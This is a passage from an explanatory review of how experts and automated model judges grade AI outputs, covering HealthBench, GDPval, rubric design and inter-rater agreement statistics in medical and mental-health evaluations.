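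OpenAI measured the judge's agreement with physicians by macro-F1, which averages its success on "met" and "not met" verdicts, so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common verdict. If physicians marked 80% of cases as met, a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 80% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.44. GPT-4.1 reached 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* got 0.707 when it repeated the test on a sample. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* that doctors agreed with one another about as well.

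No judge could score 1 on this measure, because when two physicians disagree about the same reply, the judge must disagree with at least one of them. The result is good evidence that GPT-4.1 can apply the consensus criteria about as consistently as a physician. It is weaker evidence about the criteria written for single conversations, which make up most of the rubrics, because the physicians' grades did not cover them.

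### Errors that no criterion mentions

Even a judge that decides every criterion correctly can give a dangerous reply a high score. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model that had not seen the rubric insert one clinical error into each of a set of replies written by o3, a different model. They then scored both versions against the same rubric. In one example, the altered reply gave a hundred times the correct dose, but its score was indistinguishable from the original's. Scores often stayed the same on HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks.

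Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, checked 117 of the altered HealthBench replies, with two reviewers per reply. In about 80% of reviews, they judged that the inserted error would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A rubric could reasonably ignore some of the remaining errors.

Rubrics caught more errors when they named specific facts to check. In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues used detailed rubrics written by a model to compare correct answers with incorrect ones. They calculated how often the correct answer scored higher, counting a tie as half. For the errors hardest to detect, the result was 0.792, compared with 0.5 for guessing. When they removed the criteria that checked facts, the result fell to 0.662 and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

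Physicians can't list every false statement a model might make. A doctor who reads the whole reply may notice an absurd dose, but a judge using a fixed list of criteria can't deduct points for it unless one of them covers doses. Farrow and colleagues caught some of the missed errors by adding criteria for known types of error, and by checking replies against medical sources. Both methods also flagged some of the original replies, so their results would need human review.

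OpenAI has since produced *HealthBench Professional*, which covers consultations about care, medical writing and research. Physicians wrote the conversations using a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, and three or more physicians wrote and adjudicated each rubric in three phases. Farrow and colleagues found the same blind spot in this benchmark, despite the additional reviewers. OpenAI also selected conversations that its current models handled poorly. As with Humanity's Last Exam, selecting for difficulty can increase the share of faulty questions.

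### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on work from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience contributed 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, and the finished work for each. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours and may require a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document.

For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation received the request and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, some by people and some by models. They ranked the pieces and explained their choices. Each model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt. Each comparison took more than an hour, so grading one model took about 2,000 hours of professional time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, produced work that matched or beat the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

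The graders could react to a mistake nobody had anticipated, which HealthBench's judge often can't do. But readers can't see exactly which standards the graders applied. The graders considered style and layout as well as accuracy, and each could weigh these differently. They may also have recognised some of the models, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes gave its own name.

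A win rate also counts all losses equally, whereas HealthBench can give a dangerous mistake a larger penalty. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to review the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. These experts most often judged its work acceptable but not as good as the human's. In about 29% of the ratings, they judged it bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% where they judged it catastrophic. In 23% of the ratings, they preferred GPT-5's work.

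To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a value of 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts is

1 − |H₁ − H₂|.

Agreement between two graders scores 1 if their verdicts are identical, 0 if they are opposite, and 0.5 if one calls a tie and the other states a preference. Experts averaged 70.8% agreement with one another, and an automated grader built on GPT-5 averaged 65.7% with the experts.

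Two graders who guessed without looking at the work would agree at least 50% of the time on this measure. The experts were about 21 points above that minimum and the automated grader about 16, so the five-point gap is about a quarter of the experts' margin.

The automated grader agreed with experts most often about weak models, because their work is easy to tell from a professional's. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, and two graders who each chose its work at random at that rate would agree on 78% of cases. The automated grader agreed less with experts about OpenAI's strongest models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers, and they don't recommend the grader as a full substitute for experts.

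*GDPval* (2026), the conference version, keeps the 44 occupations but now describes the tasks as knowledge work, which is more fitting because the test leaves out manual labour.

*MKA* (2026), a newer test of AI agents on professional tasks, uses GDPval's agreement measure but has graders decide whether the work meets each criterion on a list. Experts agreed with one another 99.8% of the time, and the automated judge agreed with them 96.2% of the time. Some of the judge's mistakes came from rejecting wording that experts accepted as equivalent.

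The tasks and graders differ from GDPval's, but the narrower questions probably explain much of the higher agreement. Two accountants may disagree about which report is better but agree that one report contains the correct total. They may also disagree about whether the rubric should check the total, which the 99.8% figure doesn't measure.

### From experts to scores in a teaching chatbot

Few teams can afford 262 physicians or thousands of hours of grading. The teaching-chatbot team that Szymanski and colleagues followed had three developers, with help from coworkers who advise lecturers. At each stage, the developers replaced the experts' work with something cheaper, and some of the experts' knowledge was lost.

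The developers first hoped to record real consultations, which could show the chatbot how experts give advice and provide a standard for judging its replies. They dropped the idea because recording might have discouraged lecturers from coming and damaged their trust in the service. Four staged conversations produced too little material and took too long to clean up. The team then built another chatbot that played a lecturer, and the 18 experts produced their practice dialogues by typing replies to it.

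These simulated dialogues lacked much of what makes a real consultation difficult. One expert described lecturers who arrive in a vulnerable position and need help that won't put their careers at risk, a situation that an invented lecturer could hardly reproduce. The simulated questions also became repetitive. Another expert could do only two or three at a time and chose the more interesting ones, so the collection may underrepresent routine problems.

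The developers had too few dialogues to train the chatbot, so they generated 1,000 synthetic ones in the same style. They had no time to check these directly and assessed only the chatbot they trained on them. Any bad advice in the synthetic dialogues could therefore have passed into the chatbot without an expert seeing it.

The developers also wrote the first draft of the scoring criteria, using online guidance about good teaching consultations. They found the draft too generic and held three 90-minute workshops with two experts in each. The experts edited the draft, checked an automated judge's scores against the chatbot's replies, and tried the chatbot themselves. Where they disagreed with the judge, they clarified the wording or the rating scale.

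The experts could not immediately see how changing a criterion affected the scores. Several found it hard to remember that they were assessing the criteria rather than the chatbot, and one wanted to read the criteria beforehand to relate them to real work. The experts made mostly small edits. The final criteria were more precise than the draft but kept the structure that people without teaching expertise had given them.

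The developers took over the grading from the experts, then adjusted the automated judge's instructions until its rankings more closely matched both the experts' and their own. Its rankings therefore reflected a mixture of expert and non-expert opinion. Its scores could still shift when the developers changed its instructions.

The developers also considered dropping criteria on which most replies received full marks, because such criteria couldn't show which model was better. This is sensible for comparing two models, but if both always protected a lecturer's confidentiality, the confidentiality criterion could be dropped, and nobody would notice if a later version started to fail it.

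Szymanski and colleagues studied a single team, and the researcher who observed it was also a member. Nobody measured how much the scores would have differed if experts had graded everything. The study identifies where expertise was lost, but the loss may have had little effect on the final comparison between models.

### Who writes the criteria, and why they change

In 2024, Annalisa Szymanski and colleagues compared criteria written by domain experts, lay users and language models. The experts drew on professional knowledge and wrote the most specific criteria. Lay users paid more attention to whether an answer was clear and easy to use, while models tended to write general criteria that echoed the wording of the prompt. The researchers recommended involving experts early and supplementing their work with criteria from lay users and models. For example, a dietitian might catch excess potassium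 in a meal plan that a patient might miss, but overlook that the plan is confusing.

*ClinAlign* (2026) offers some evidence that physicians improve criteria drafted by a model. It used rubrics to train models and found larger gains on HealthBench when physicians had revised the rubrics first. Since physicians also wrote HealthBench's rubrics, part of the gain may come from closer agreement with physicians' preferences rather than better medical advice.

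Seeing a draft rubric first can also limit which criteria experts think of. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people with experience grading business-school work wrote their own checklist for each question and graded the answer with it before they saw the automated rubric and score. This takes longer than editing a draft, but it is more likely than the teaching experts' workshops to reveal criteria that the draft left out.

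Experts also change their criteria after they see what models produce. Shreya Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift" in 2024, after watching practitioners build automated evaluations. People need criteria to grade answers, but the grading helps them discover what those criteria are. A physician might begin by rewarding any advice to see a doctor, then want to penalise unnecessary referrals after reading ten replies that send people to a doctor for a paper cut.

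The new criterion may be better, but evaluators have to regrade the earlier answers with it, or the models graded later will face a different standard. The changes can also favour certain models. If physicians revise a rubric while reading one model's replies, they will add penalties for its typical mistakes and may leave out mistakes typical of a model they haven't seen. Evaluators can reduce this problem by developing the rubric on replies from several models and finalising it before they score new replies.

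Automated judges can help find criteria that need revision. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about patients' records, compared different judges' verdicts on each criterion. The judges disagreed most about criteria that an independent group of experts had also found underspecified. One concerned when to switch a patient to a narrower antibiotic, and another concerned a heart-failure treatment whose correct use depends on when the patient was treated. The team sent such criteria back to experts. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence that a criterion is clear, since similar models may misread it in the same way.

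### Can an automated judge stand in for the experts?

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used language models to judge other systems' output. Thirteen of the studies reported a rate of agreement with experts, which ranged from 0.66 to 0.96 with a median of 0.83.

The judges generally did better when they had something definite to check. Agreement was 0.89 for whether patients' records supported statements in hospital summaries, and 0.73 for the quality of mental-health counselling. It was lowest for sorting relationships between biomedical terms into four fine-grained categories, and highest when a group of four models scored multiple-choice questions based on medical guidelines. Because the tasks and scoring methods differed so much, the range can't show which judge is best. Raw agreement can also overstate a judge's performance when one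 verdict is much more common than the others. In one study, agreement was 0.80, but kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was only 0.59.

The choice of experts to compare a judge with can matter just as much. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yuhao Chen, Bo Wen and Farhana Zulkernine in which a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts 51% of the time.

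Suppose three experts each answer yes or no about 100 summaries. They are unanimous on 60 and split two to one on 40. The judge matches the experts on 45 of the unanimous cases and sides with the majority on 20 of the split ones, so it agrees with the majority on 65 summaries. But it agrees with at least one expert on 85, because either answer matches at least one expert whenever they split. The "at least one" standard gets easier to meet as the experts disagree more, so a high score on it may reflect their disagreement more than the judge's performance.

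Comparing a model judge with a single expert can also be misleading. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), seven physicians decided by majority vote whether clinical summaries contained certain facts. A jury of ten models agreed with the majority at a kappa of 81%, against 67% for a single physician. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −1 to 29 points, which suggests that the jury was not much worse than a physician but doesn't establish that it was better. The jury also had an advantage because it combined ten opinions.

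In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) used records of 300 cases from a public hospital in Johannesburg. For each case, two specialists agreed on a diagnosis and then scored one model's diagnosis from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Scoring ten models on every case would have required more than 10,000 evaluations, so the researchers gave that work to a jury of three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compared the jury with a second panel of experts.

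They then measured how closely the jury's scores, and those of a second human panel, matched the original specialists' scores. Rank correlation shows whether two graders put answers in a similar order, while weighted kappa also reflects how far apart their scores are.

| Quality scored | Rank correlation: jury | Rank correlation: second panel | Weighted kappa: jury | Weighted kappa: second panel |
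|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| List of alternative diagnoses | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The jury matched the original specialists better than the second panel did on every measure, although the two kappas for safety were almost equal. The second panel scored only 30 cases, so its figures are uncertain. It also worked without the patients' records and had to compare the model's answer with the specialists' written conclusions. The jury didn't have the records either, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but a second panel that had examined the records might have agreed better with the original specialists.

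The jury ranked the answers similarly to the specialists but scored them about one point lower on the five-point scale, which probably explains why its advantage was smaller on kappa. Bassett and colleagues corrected the low scores with isotonic regression, which converts each jury score into the specialists' typical score without reversing the order. Because no score could rise above 5, the correction shrank the gap between the best and worst models from 29% to 13%. Someone who saw only the corrected scores might conclude that the choice of model hardly mattered.

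Newer models can be much harsher graders. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven recent models with the teaching assistants who had marked 56 student projects. All seven models' average marks were lower than the assistants', by 6 to 48 points out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5 marked 41 points lower on average, yet its marks had the highest correlation with the assistants' (0.74). The lowest correlation (0.46) was for Claude Haiku 4.5, which marked only 6 points lower.

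Opus 5.5 would be the better of these two for ranking the projects. But with a pass mark of 60, it would typically fail a project that the assistants had given 85. The study can't show whose standard was right, because the models used a slightly different rubric and had no report of what happened when the students' code ran, and the assistants may have been generous.

A judge with high average agreement can also be weak on the errors that matter most. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), GPT-4o-mini judged answers to questions about health records. It agreed with the majority of three physicians on 96.2% of 79 answers, more often than the physicians agreed with one another. But agreement was only 83% for omissions and 73% for hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. The 73% would be more useful to a hospital that wanted to detect hallucinations.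 The 96.2% probably measures only agreement on whether an answer was right or wrong, since the rates for omissions and hallucinations are too low to average that much.

Li and colleagues found other weaknesses that average scores can hide. Some judges rewarded fluent writing despite factual mistakes. One judge built on GPT-4o altered the problem it was supposed to check, then solved the altered version. A judge may also miss errors made by a related model, because both learned from similar data. Bassett and colleagues, however, found no sign that their jurors favoured their own diagnoses.

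GPT-4o was the most common judge in the review, and the leading models of late 2026 are much stronger. They may make fewer of these mistakes, but the marks for the student projects suggest that evaluators still need to compare each new judge with experts on the task in question. Li and colleagues recommend using judges for routine cases and passing uncertain or high-stakes ones to experts. The experts should also check some cases where all the judges agree, because the judges may all have made the same mistake.

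## How far do experts agree when they grade the same answers?

Evaluators usually check an automated judge by comparing its grades with those of experts. That comparison means little if the experts disagree with one another, and published figures for agreement between experts range from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Some panels do share a standard more than others, but the figures also depend on the statistic used, the kind of judgement the experts make, and how much the answers differ in quality.

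### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of answers on which two graders give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that graders would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each grader accepted the same number of answers but chose them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

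Suppose two physicians each accept 90 of 100 answers. They both accept 85 and both reject 5, so they agree on 90. If each accepted 90% of answers at random, they would agree on 82% on average, because both would accept 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both would reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each had accepted only 50 answers and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.80.

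Percent agreement and kappa can even rank the same pairs of graders in opposite orders. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared an automated judge with two experts on whether counselling replies were harmful. The judge agreed with expert A more often than with expert B (86.8% against 80.0%), but its kappa with A was lower (0.327 against 0.387). Expert A and the judge had each marked about 90% of the replies as harmful, so chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement between them.

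Kappa compares two graders at a time. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders, allows for missing scores, and can treat some disagreements as worse than others:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

Dₒ is the average disagreement between scores for the same answer, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between scores paired at random. For numerical scores, researchers often square the gap between two scores, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. For the two physicians who each accept 90 answers, alpha is about 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

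The intraclass correlation (ICC) divides the variation in scores into parts. In a version often used when every grader scores every answer,

ICC = σ²(answers) / [σ²(answers) + σ²(graders) + σ²(residual)].

The first variance reflects real differences between answers, and the second reflects differences in the graders' severity. The residual covers everything else, including carelessness and differences of opinion about particular answers. An ICC of 0.27 means that 27% of the variation comes from real differences between the answers.

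A strict grader lowers alpha and the ICC by different amounts. Suppose one grader gives a third of a large set of answers 3 points, a third 4 and a third 5, and a colleague scores every answer two points lower. They put the answers in the same order, and their scores have a correlation of 1, but the ICC is only 0.25 and alpha with squared distances is −0.2. Graders can therefore have a negative alpha even when they agree completely about which answers are better.

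Researchers also use different scales to interpret agreement. The kappa of 0.387 is "fair" on a widely used scale by Landis and Koch, while under a common guideline for the ICC, anything below 0.40 is "poor". Krippendorff advised against drawing conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.67. None of these scales apply to plain percentages, such as the 70.8% average agreement among GDPval's graders.

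### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies to invented messages about mental health, 90 each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The messages described problems ranging from suicidal thoughts to ADHD, at three levels of severity, and varied in how frank they were.

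The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, scoring practice replies and discussing their differences. Each then scored every reply alone, from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. The table gives alpha, the ICC for a single psychiatrist, and the average score from each of the three.

| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
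|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
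| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Agreement was poor on every factor and lowest on boundaries, which covers how clearly a reply explains the model's limits and recommends professional help. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others systematically scored it low. If this means that they ranked the replies in opposite orders, it is wrong, because the ICC was small but reliably positive (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.123). The more likely cause is a difference in severity, since psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. Jafari and colleagues add that C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A had given a 4, but this is weak evidence of a pattern because C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies.

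Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement on each topic by calculating the average distance between the psychiatrists' three scores for a reply and the mean of those scores. Scores of 3, 4 and 5 would give a distance of 0.67 points. The distance was largest for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations (0.602), followed by those about suicidal thoughts (0.598) and self-harm (0.566), and smallest for ADHD (0.461). These detailed results differ slightly from the abstract, which lists suicide and self-harm above every other category. Seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm. But the difference between suicide and ADHD was only 0.137 points on a five-point scale (confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256), so the psychiatrists disagreed nearly as much about the less dangerous topics.

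Psychiatrists disagree about patients too. In field trials of DSM-5, the US manual of mental disorders, agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis, even though the clinicians had much more information than one message and one reply.

### Principled disagreement or error?

Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist after the scoring. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed those that avoided active harm. B cared most about whether a reply would encourage the person to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure. C emphasised cultural context and wanted the model to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, while A thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

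Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle and that better measurement would not resolve the disagreement. The interviews support this for boundaries, where A and C wanted different things from an AI. But the rubric probably contributed to the gap in their scores. It describes a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 requires a clear statement of the model's role. A reply with no disclaimer that doesn't overstep fits neither description. C may have given 2s based on the words "no disclaimer", while A gave credit for an implied limit. Separate questions about disclaimers and overstepping might have removed much of the gap, even if A and C still disagreed about whether a disclaimer is necessary.

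The evidence for the other factors is weaker. Each outlook had one representative, so the study can't separate the effect of caring about culture from C's personal habits. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so we don't know how consistent their own scores would be over time. They also explained their approach after scoring, and people can usually find a reason for what they have already done. B's scores for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.90, which suggests that B may have scored an overall impression instead of judging the two separately. That would be a measurement problem even if B's impression was based on principle.

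The harm scores are also hard to interpret, because Jafari and colleagues describe the scale in two opposite ways. In the rubric, 5 means no foreseeable harm and 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely, but in the results they treat high scores as meaning more harm. They conclude that C, whose averages were 4.73 and 4.78, saw the replies as both the most harmful and the least adequate. They take this as evidence of a coherent outlook.

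The rubric's direction is probably right, since the psychiatrists had its wording in front of them as they scored. If the scale ran the other way, all three would also have considered the typical reply quite dangerous, which is hard to reconcile with A's readiness to pass replies that avoided active harm. If 5 means no harm, C saw less danger than either colleague and was much stricter about disclaimers and empathy. C may still have had a coherent outlook, but it would differ from the one Jafari and colleagues describe.

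The researchers call their study an "existence proof" and ask others to repeat it with more experts. It shows that psychiatrists can disagree badly even after a joint training session. A stronger test of their explanation would classify a larger group of psychiatrists by outlook before the scoring and have them score some replies twice. If outlook is the cause, psychiatrists who share an outlook should agree more with each other than with the rest, and scores should differ more between outlooks than between one person's two scores for the same reply.

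### Why an average looks more reliable than one grader

Across all eight factors, the ICC was 0.269 for one psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of three. The three did not agree any better when Jafari and colleagues calculated the higher figure. It estimates how well their average would match the average of three other psychiatrists like them, and follows from the single-grader ICC:

ICC(k graders) = k × ICC / [1 + (k − 1) × ICC].

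With three graders, this gives (3 × 0.269) / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.525. With nine, it would give 0.77, which counts as excellent under common guidelines, although any two of the nine would disagree as much as before.

Both figures are legitimate. The higher one applies to benchmark scores that average three experts, while the lower one measures how far the experts share a standard. Even a stable average can be hard to interpret. If A gives a reply a 4 for boundaries and C gives it a 2, the average is 3, which in the rubric means a partial disclaimer such as "I'm not a doctor", though the reply may contain no such disclaimer.

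Some studies report only the higher figure. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026), five senior specialists scored reports on 60 real outpatient cases without knowing which of the 16 models or 60 practising physicians had written each one. They scored nine parts of each report, such as the diagnosis and the prescription, on a five-point scale. The ICC for the average of all five specialists ranged from 0.748 for instructions on taking the medicine to 0.940 for the Western diagnosis. The same formula, worked backwards, gives about 0.37 to 0.76 for a single specialist. That is still higher than the psychiatrists' agreement, but the gap is much smaller than it looks when 0.940 is compared with 0.269.

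Agreement also rises when an expert is compared with a majority instead of another individual. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians mark models' answers to 200 questions. The average kappa was 0.612 between two physicians, but 0.709 between each physician and the majority of the other nine, because a majority is less erratic than any one of its members. An automated judge that matches a majority at 0.69 has therefore done about as well as a typical physician, and the score doesn't show that it agrees with physicians better than they agree with one another.

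### Panels that agreed better

Two more studies of medical answers reported fairly high agreement. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), two separate groups of Chinese physicians graded 11 models' answers to 250 cases, applying 30 yes-or-no criteria to each answer, which produced 82,500 pairs of decisions. One group had 90 members, mostly residents still in training, and the other had 45, mostly more senior physicians. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro-F1 as in HealthBench, ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which model had written the answers.

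Macro-F1 doesn't correct for chance agreement. The two groups marked 51.0% and 54.3% of the criteria as met, and random decisions at those rates would have scored about 0.50. On a scale like kappa's, where chance agreement scores 0, the results are very roughly 0.4 to 0.7.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested a rubric called VERA-MH on 90 simulated conversations between a chatbot and a model playing a user, often one at risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation independently, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.77. Suicide was one of the topics that divided the psychiatrists most, but these clinicians agreed more closely, so the subject alone cannot explain the psychiatrists' low agreement.

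The table gives roughly comparable figures for the five studies. The last column uses the conversions above where a study did not report agreement between single graders or did not correct for chance.

| Study | What the experts judged | Reported figure | Rough agreement between single graders, beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Eight qualities of mental-health replies, from 1 to 5 | Single-grader ICC of 0.087–0.295 | 0.1–0.3 |
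| Xie and colleagues | Nine parts of a case report, from 1 to 5 | Five-grader ICC of 0.748–0.940 | 0.4–0.8 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 30 yes-or-no criteria for each answer | Macro-F1 of 0.706–0.837 | 0.4–0.7 |
| Philipp and colleagues | Whether a short answer is correct | Mean kappa of 0.612 | 0.6 |
| Bentley and colleagues | A chatbot's handling of suicide risk, in four categories | Alpha of 0.77 | 0.8 |

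These coefficients don't measure exactly the same thing, so small differences between the rows mean little.

### Facts, impressions and predictions

The German physicians had an easier task than the psychiatrists. Each question was a sentence with one gap, such as the name of the hormone that lowers blood sugar, and the physicians could see a reference answer, so they mainly had to decide whether a model's wording meant the same thing. They could also abstain when they lacked the expertise, and they abstained more often on harder questions. Philipp and colleagues excluded abstentions when calculating agreement, which probably raised it somewhat. The physicians reached this level of agreement without any joint training or discussion.

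The same physicians also rated each question as easy, medium or hard, but alpha for these ratings was only 0.208. They had no reference to consult, and a question that is easy for a neurologist may be hard for a paediatrician. The physicians and questions were the same in both tasks, so differences between panels can't explain the lower agreement.

In other studies, members of the same panel also agreed less on some criteria than on others. For the benchmark of Chinese laboratory cases, Zhao and colleagues compared each of three physicians with a reference based on the other two, with a fourth physician settling disputes. Kappa averaged 0.810 overall but was between 0.48 and 0.69 for criteria about applying medical evidence to the patient. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts scored 60 emotional-support replies for three qualities. Kappa was 0.80 for "Soothe", 0.69 for "Reframe"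 and 0.40 for "Endorse". With so few replies, the confidence interval for "Endorse" ran from 0.04 to 0.64, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Most of the factors the psychiatrists scored required an impression or a prediction. To score the likelihood of harm, they had to estimate the chance that an unknown person would act on a harmful suggestion. B said that each rater had to imagine who was receiving the reply, and that another psychiatrist might imagine someone else. Some of their disagreement may therefore have been about the user rather than the reply.

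### The spread of quality

Experts agree more easily when some answers are excellent and others terrible. Suppose the graders' severity and the residual together contribute a variance of 0.5. If the variance in the answers' quality is 1, the ICC is 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. If the same graders score a more uniform set with a variance of 0.25, the ICC falls to 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33, even though they are just as careful and strict.

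This probably explains why the five specialists in Xie and colleagues' study seemed to agree better about models than about doctors, with an ICC for prescriptions of 0.903 for models and 0.668 for doctors. The models varied enormously. DeepSeek-R1 outscored the doctors' average in 58 of the 60 cases, while a specialised model called BianCang gave 42 of the 60 patients the same diagnosis, including one with kidney disease and one with breast cancer. Specialists can easily agree that such a report is bad without sharing a philosophy. For the doctors' prescriptions, the ICC for a single specialist works out at 0.29, about the same as the psychiatrists' best result.

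The effect is even clearer in the scores for instructions on taking the medicine. The ICC was 0.645 for models alone and 0.643 for doctors alone, but 0.748 for both together. Several models outscored the doctors by more than a point on this part, so combining the two groups widened the range of scores and raised the ICC.

The psychiatrists' average harm scores lay between 3.9 and 4.8, which is near the safe end of the scale if 5 means no harm. The ICCs for harm may therefore be low partly because the psychiatrists considered most of the replies safe, which left only small differences to grade. A benchmark that compares only good models will face the same problem, because the closer the models are in quality, the more their ranking depends on judgements about which experts disagree.

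In *MedTutor* (2026), two radiologists rated teaching material produced by a language model. Alpha was 0.661 for textbook summaries from one model but 0.048 for multiple-choice questions. The developers suggest that the questions needed more detailed scoring guidelines. That may be right, but alpha would also be close to zero if both radiologists gave nearly every question a high mark and differed on a few. The distribution of their scores would show which explanation is correct.

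Kappa has the same sensitivity when one verdict is rare. The German physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from the small model Gemma 3 4B, most of which were wrong, and on 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B. Yet kappa was lower for the small model, at 0.618 against 0.656. Philipp and colleagues also report an adjusted kappa, 2pₒ − 1, which always assumes that chance agreement is 50%. By this measure, agreement was again higher for the small model, at 0.783 against 0.659. Reporting the raw percentages and the numbers of accepted answers would let readers see why the coefficients differ.

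### Scales, criteria and training

Finer categories give experts more ways to disagree. In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026), mental-health experts labelled ruptures, the strains that arise between a counsellor and a client. Their labels matched the answer key for 73.4% of 154 responses with six broad categories, but for only 55.8% with 14 subtypes. These figures measure agreement with the key, but experts who often disagree with it on subtypes will often disagree with one another too.

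Yes-or-no criteria are simpler, but experts can still disagree about what satisfies them. One case in ClinConsensus concerned a diabetic patient with chest tightness, near-fainting and high blood pressure. The two groups of physicians agreed closely on Grok 4.1 Fast's answer (0.921) but much less on Claude Opus 4.6's (0.253). Claude's answer covered the right subjects in general terms, but many criteria required specifics, such as when to call for emergency help. Some physicians accepted the general advice as enough and others did not.

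Zheng and colleagues suggest that such borderline answers explain why agreement was lower for some models. The number of graders may also explain it. In the senior group, 21 to 31 physicians graded each of the four models with the highest agreement, and 4 to 12 graded each of the other seven. With fewer graders, one person's unusual reading of a criterion affects a larger share of the decisions. The study can't separate this effect from differences between the models' answers.

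Training and clearer rules probably account for much of the high agreement on suicide risk. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an earlier version of the rubric. Pairs of clinicians using that version gave the same conversation different ratings 57% of the time. They agreed on whether the chatbot had responded appropriately to the risk in only 36% of cases. The developers blamed limited training and unclear options, and revised the rubric.

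Bentley and colleagues then gave clinicians a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one direct question about safety. The clinicians trained together and received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. All three agreed on 336 of 450 ratings, and two of the three agreed on 113 more. Pairs of clinicians therefore agreed 83% of the time, up from 43%. The conversations and rating categories had also changed, so training and clearer items may not explain the whole increase. When a clinician found no sign of risk, the form also automatically marked the other four dimensions as not relevant, so one shared judgement could count as five agreements. Bentley and colleagues recognised this problem and ran a separate check for it.

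The revised rubric also includes a rule on a question that divided the psychiatrists: failing to remind users that they are talking to an AI is suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm. Clinicians with A's views and clinicians with C's views can both apply this rule, because they only have to check whether the reminder is there. Their agreement shows that the rule is clear, but doesn't show that they would have chosen it.

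Jafari and colleagues kept their training short because they worried that longer discussion would produce conformity instead of independent judgement. The six clinicians in the VERA-MH study all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and received feedback throughout, so some of their agreement may reflect the company's own way of grading. A study could test this with clinicians from other organisations who learned the rubric only from its written instructions. If they also reached an alpha near 0.77, the agreement would come more from the rubric than from the company.

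## In what ways can an expert's judgement bias a result?

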